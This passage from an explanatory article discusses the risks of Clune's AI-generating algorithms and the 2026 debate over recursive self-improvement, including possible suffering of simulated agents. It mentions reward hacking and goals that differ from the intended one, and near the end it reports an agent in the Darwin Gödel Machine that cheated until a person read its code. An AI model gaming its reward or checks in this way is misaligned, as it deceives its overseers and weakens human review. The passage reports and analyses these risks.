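Large language models are already hard to understand, and Clune conceded in 2019 that once networks were large enough, it might not matter that those produced by an AI-GA were even harder to understand. Conventional training shares most of the other dangers. Gradient descent is also an outer loop, so it can produce a model whose goal differs from the one intended, and any training that maximizes a score can lead to reward hacking.

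The AI-GA route adds risk in at least two ways. First, the resulting systems would be harder to understand. Researchers know the architecture of a transformer because people designed it, and they have spent years building tools to look inside it. A search that invented new architectures and learning rules would make many of those tools useless, possibly just as the systems became powerful. Ecoffet and colleagues compare understanding such a network to neuroscience, which has still not worked out how the brain works. Second, the agent's values would come from a different source. A language model learns from human writing, which contains human morality as well as human vices, while an agent trained entirely in simulated competition would have been exposed to neither.

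Today's systems avoid most of this extra risk because they are only partly AI-GAs. The DGM and hyperagents write readable code around a frozen language model of a familiar kind. The risk will grow as outer loops take over more of the choices that people now make. That shift would vindicate Clune's thesis, but it would also make the resulting systems harder to control.

### Suffering among simulated agents

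Clune's fourth concern is that artificial agents might have feelings, which would matter even if the final system were safe for people. Nobody knows how matter gives rise to feelings, and he sees no good reason to think that complex artificial agents could never have them. He thinks a simulation of a human brain and body down to the last subatomic particle would probably feel what the original feels. Somebody who believes that feeling requires living tissue would disagree, so the thought experiment is more a statement of his view than an argument for it.

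The problem of suffering would arise for any sufficiently complex AI, but an AI-GA could make it much larger. Evolution produced human intelligence through an immense number of animals, many of which suffered. An algorithm modeled on evolution would create vast numbers of learners and discard nearly all of them. Clune asks, without answering, whether running such an algorithm would be ethical if suffering turned out to be necessary or merely helpful, and whether society should ban such algorithms in favor of ones that avoid suffering.

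There is little reason to think that POET's robots, with their tiny networks, feel anything when they fall. The much more complex agents that would come later might suffer, and researchers have no agreed test for when to start worrying. Some precautions would also save money. For example, simulating fewer agents for shorter lives would reduce any suffering, and Clune's approach needs this anyway to be affordable.

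### The dispute over full autonomy

These questions became a public argument in 2026. In September, Fortune published *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press report, a week after several leaders of AI companies joined a call to slow the technology down. Anthropic had just published its estimate of how much of its research Claude leads. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, called fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". He argued that AI works much faster than people, so progress speeds up as AI does more of the research.

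John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, took a calmer view. He said a kind of recursive self-improvement had been going on for years, because researchers use each generation of models to write code for the next. He thought attempts to have AI models improve AI systems had brought minor gains but no great creative leaps. Aguirre thought the companies were now much closer to such leaps.

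Recursive is the most open advocate of going ahead. It says on its website that it is time to "massively scale up safe, open-ended, recursively self-improving AI" and promises to prioritize safety throughout, but doesn't explain how. Clune himself argues for going ahead because of the benefits and because he believes somebody will do it regardless.

Aguirre and Thickstun disagree less than they seem to. Thickstun was describing what has happened so far, and the speedrun experiments, in which agents recombined known methods, support him. Aguirre objected to a process without people in it, which no company says it has reached. Inconsistent definitions add to the confusion. Some companies count any feedback from AI on a model's improvement as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for AI that works alone. Aguirre's point about speed is harder to answer. In the DGM, a person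 caught the cheating agent by reading its code, and a faster process would leave less time for such checks.
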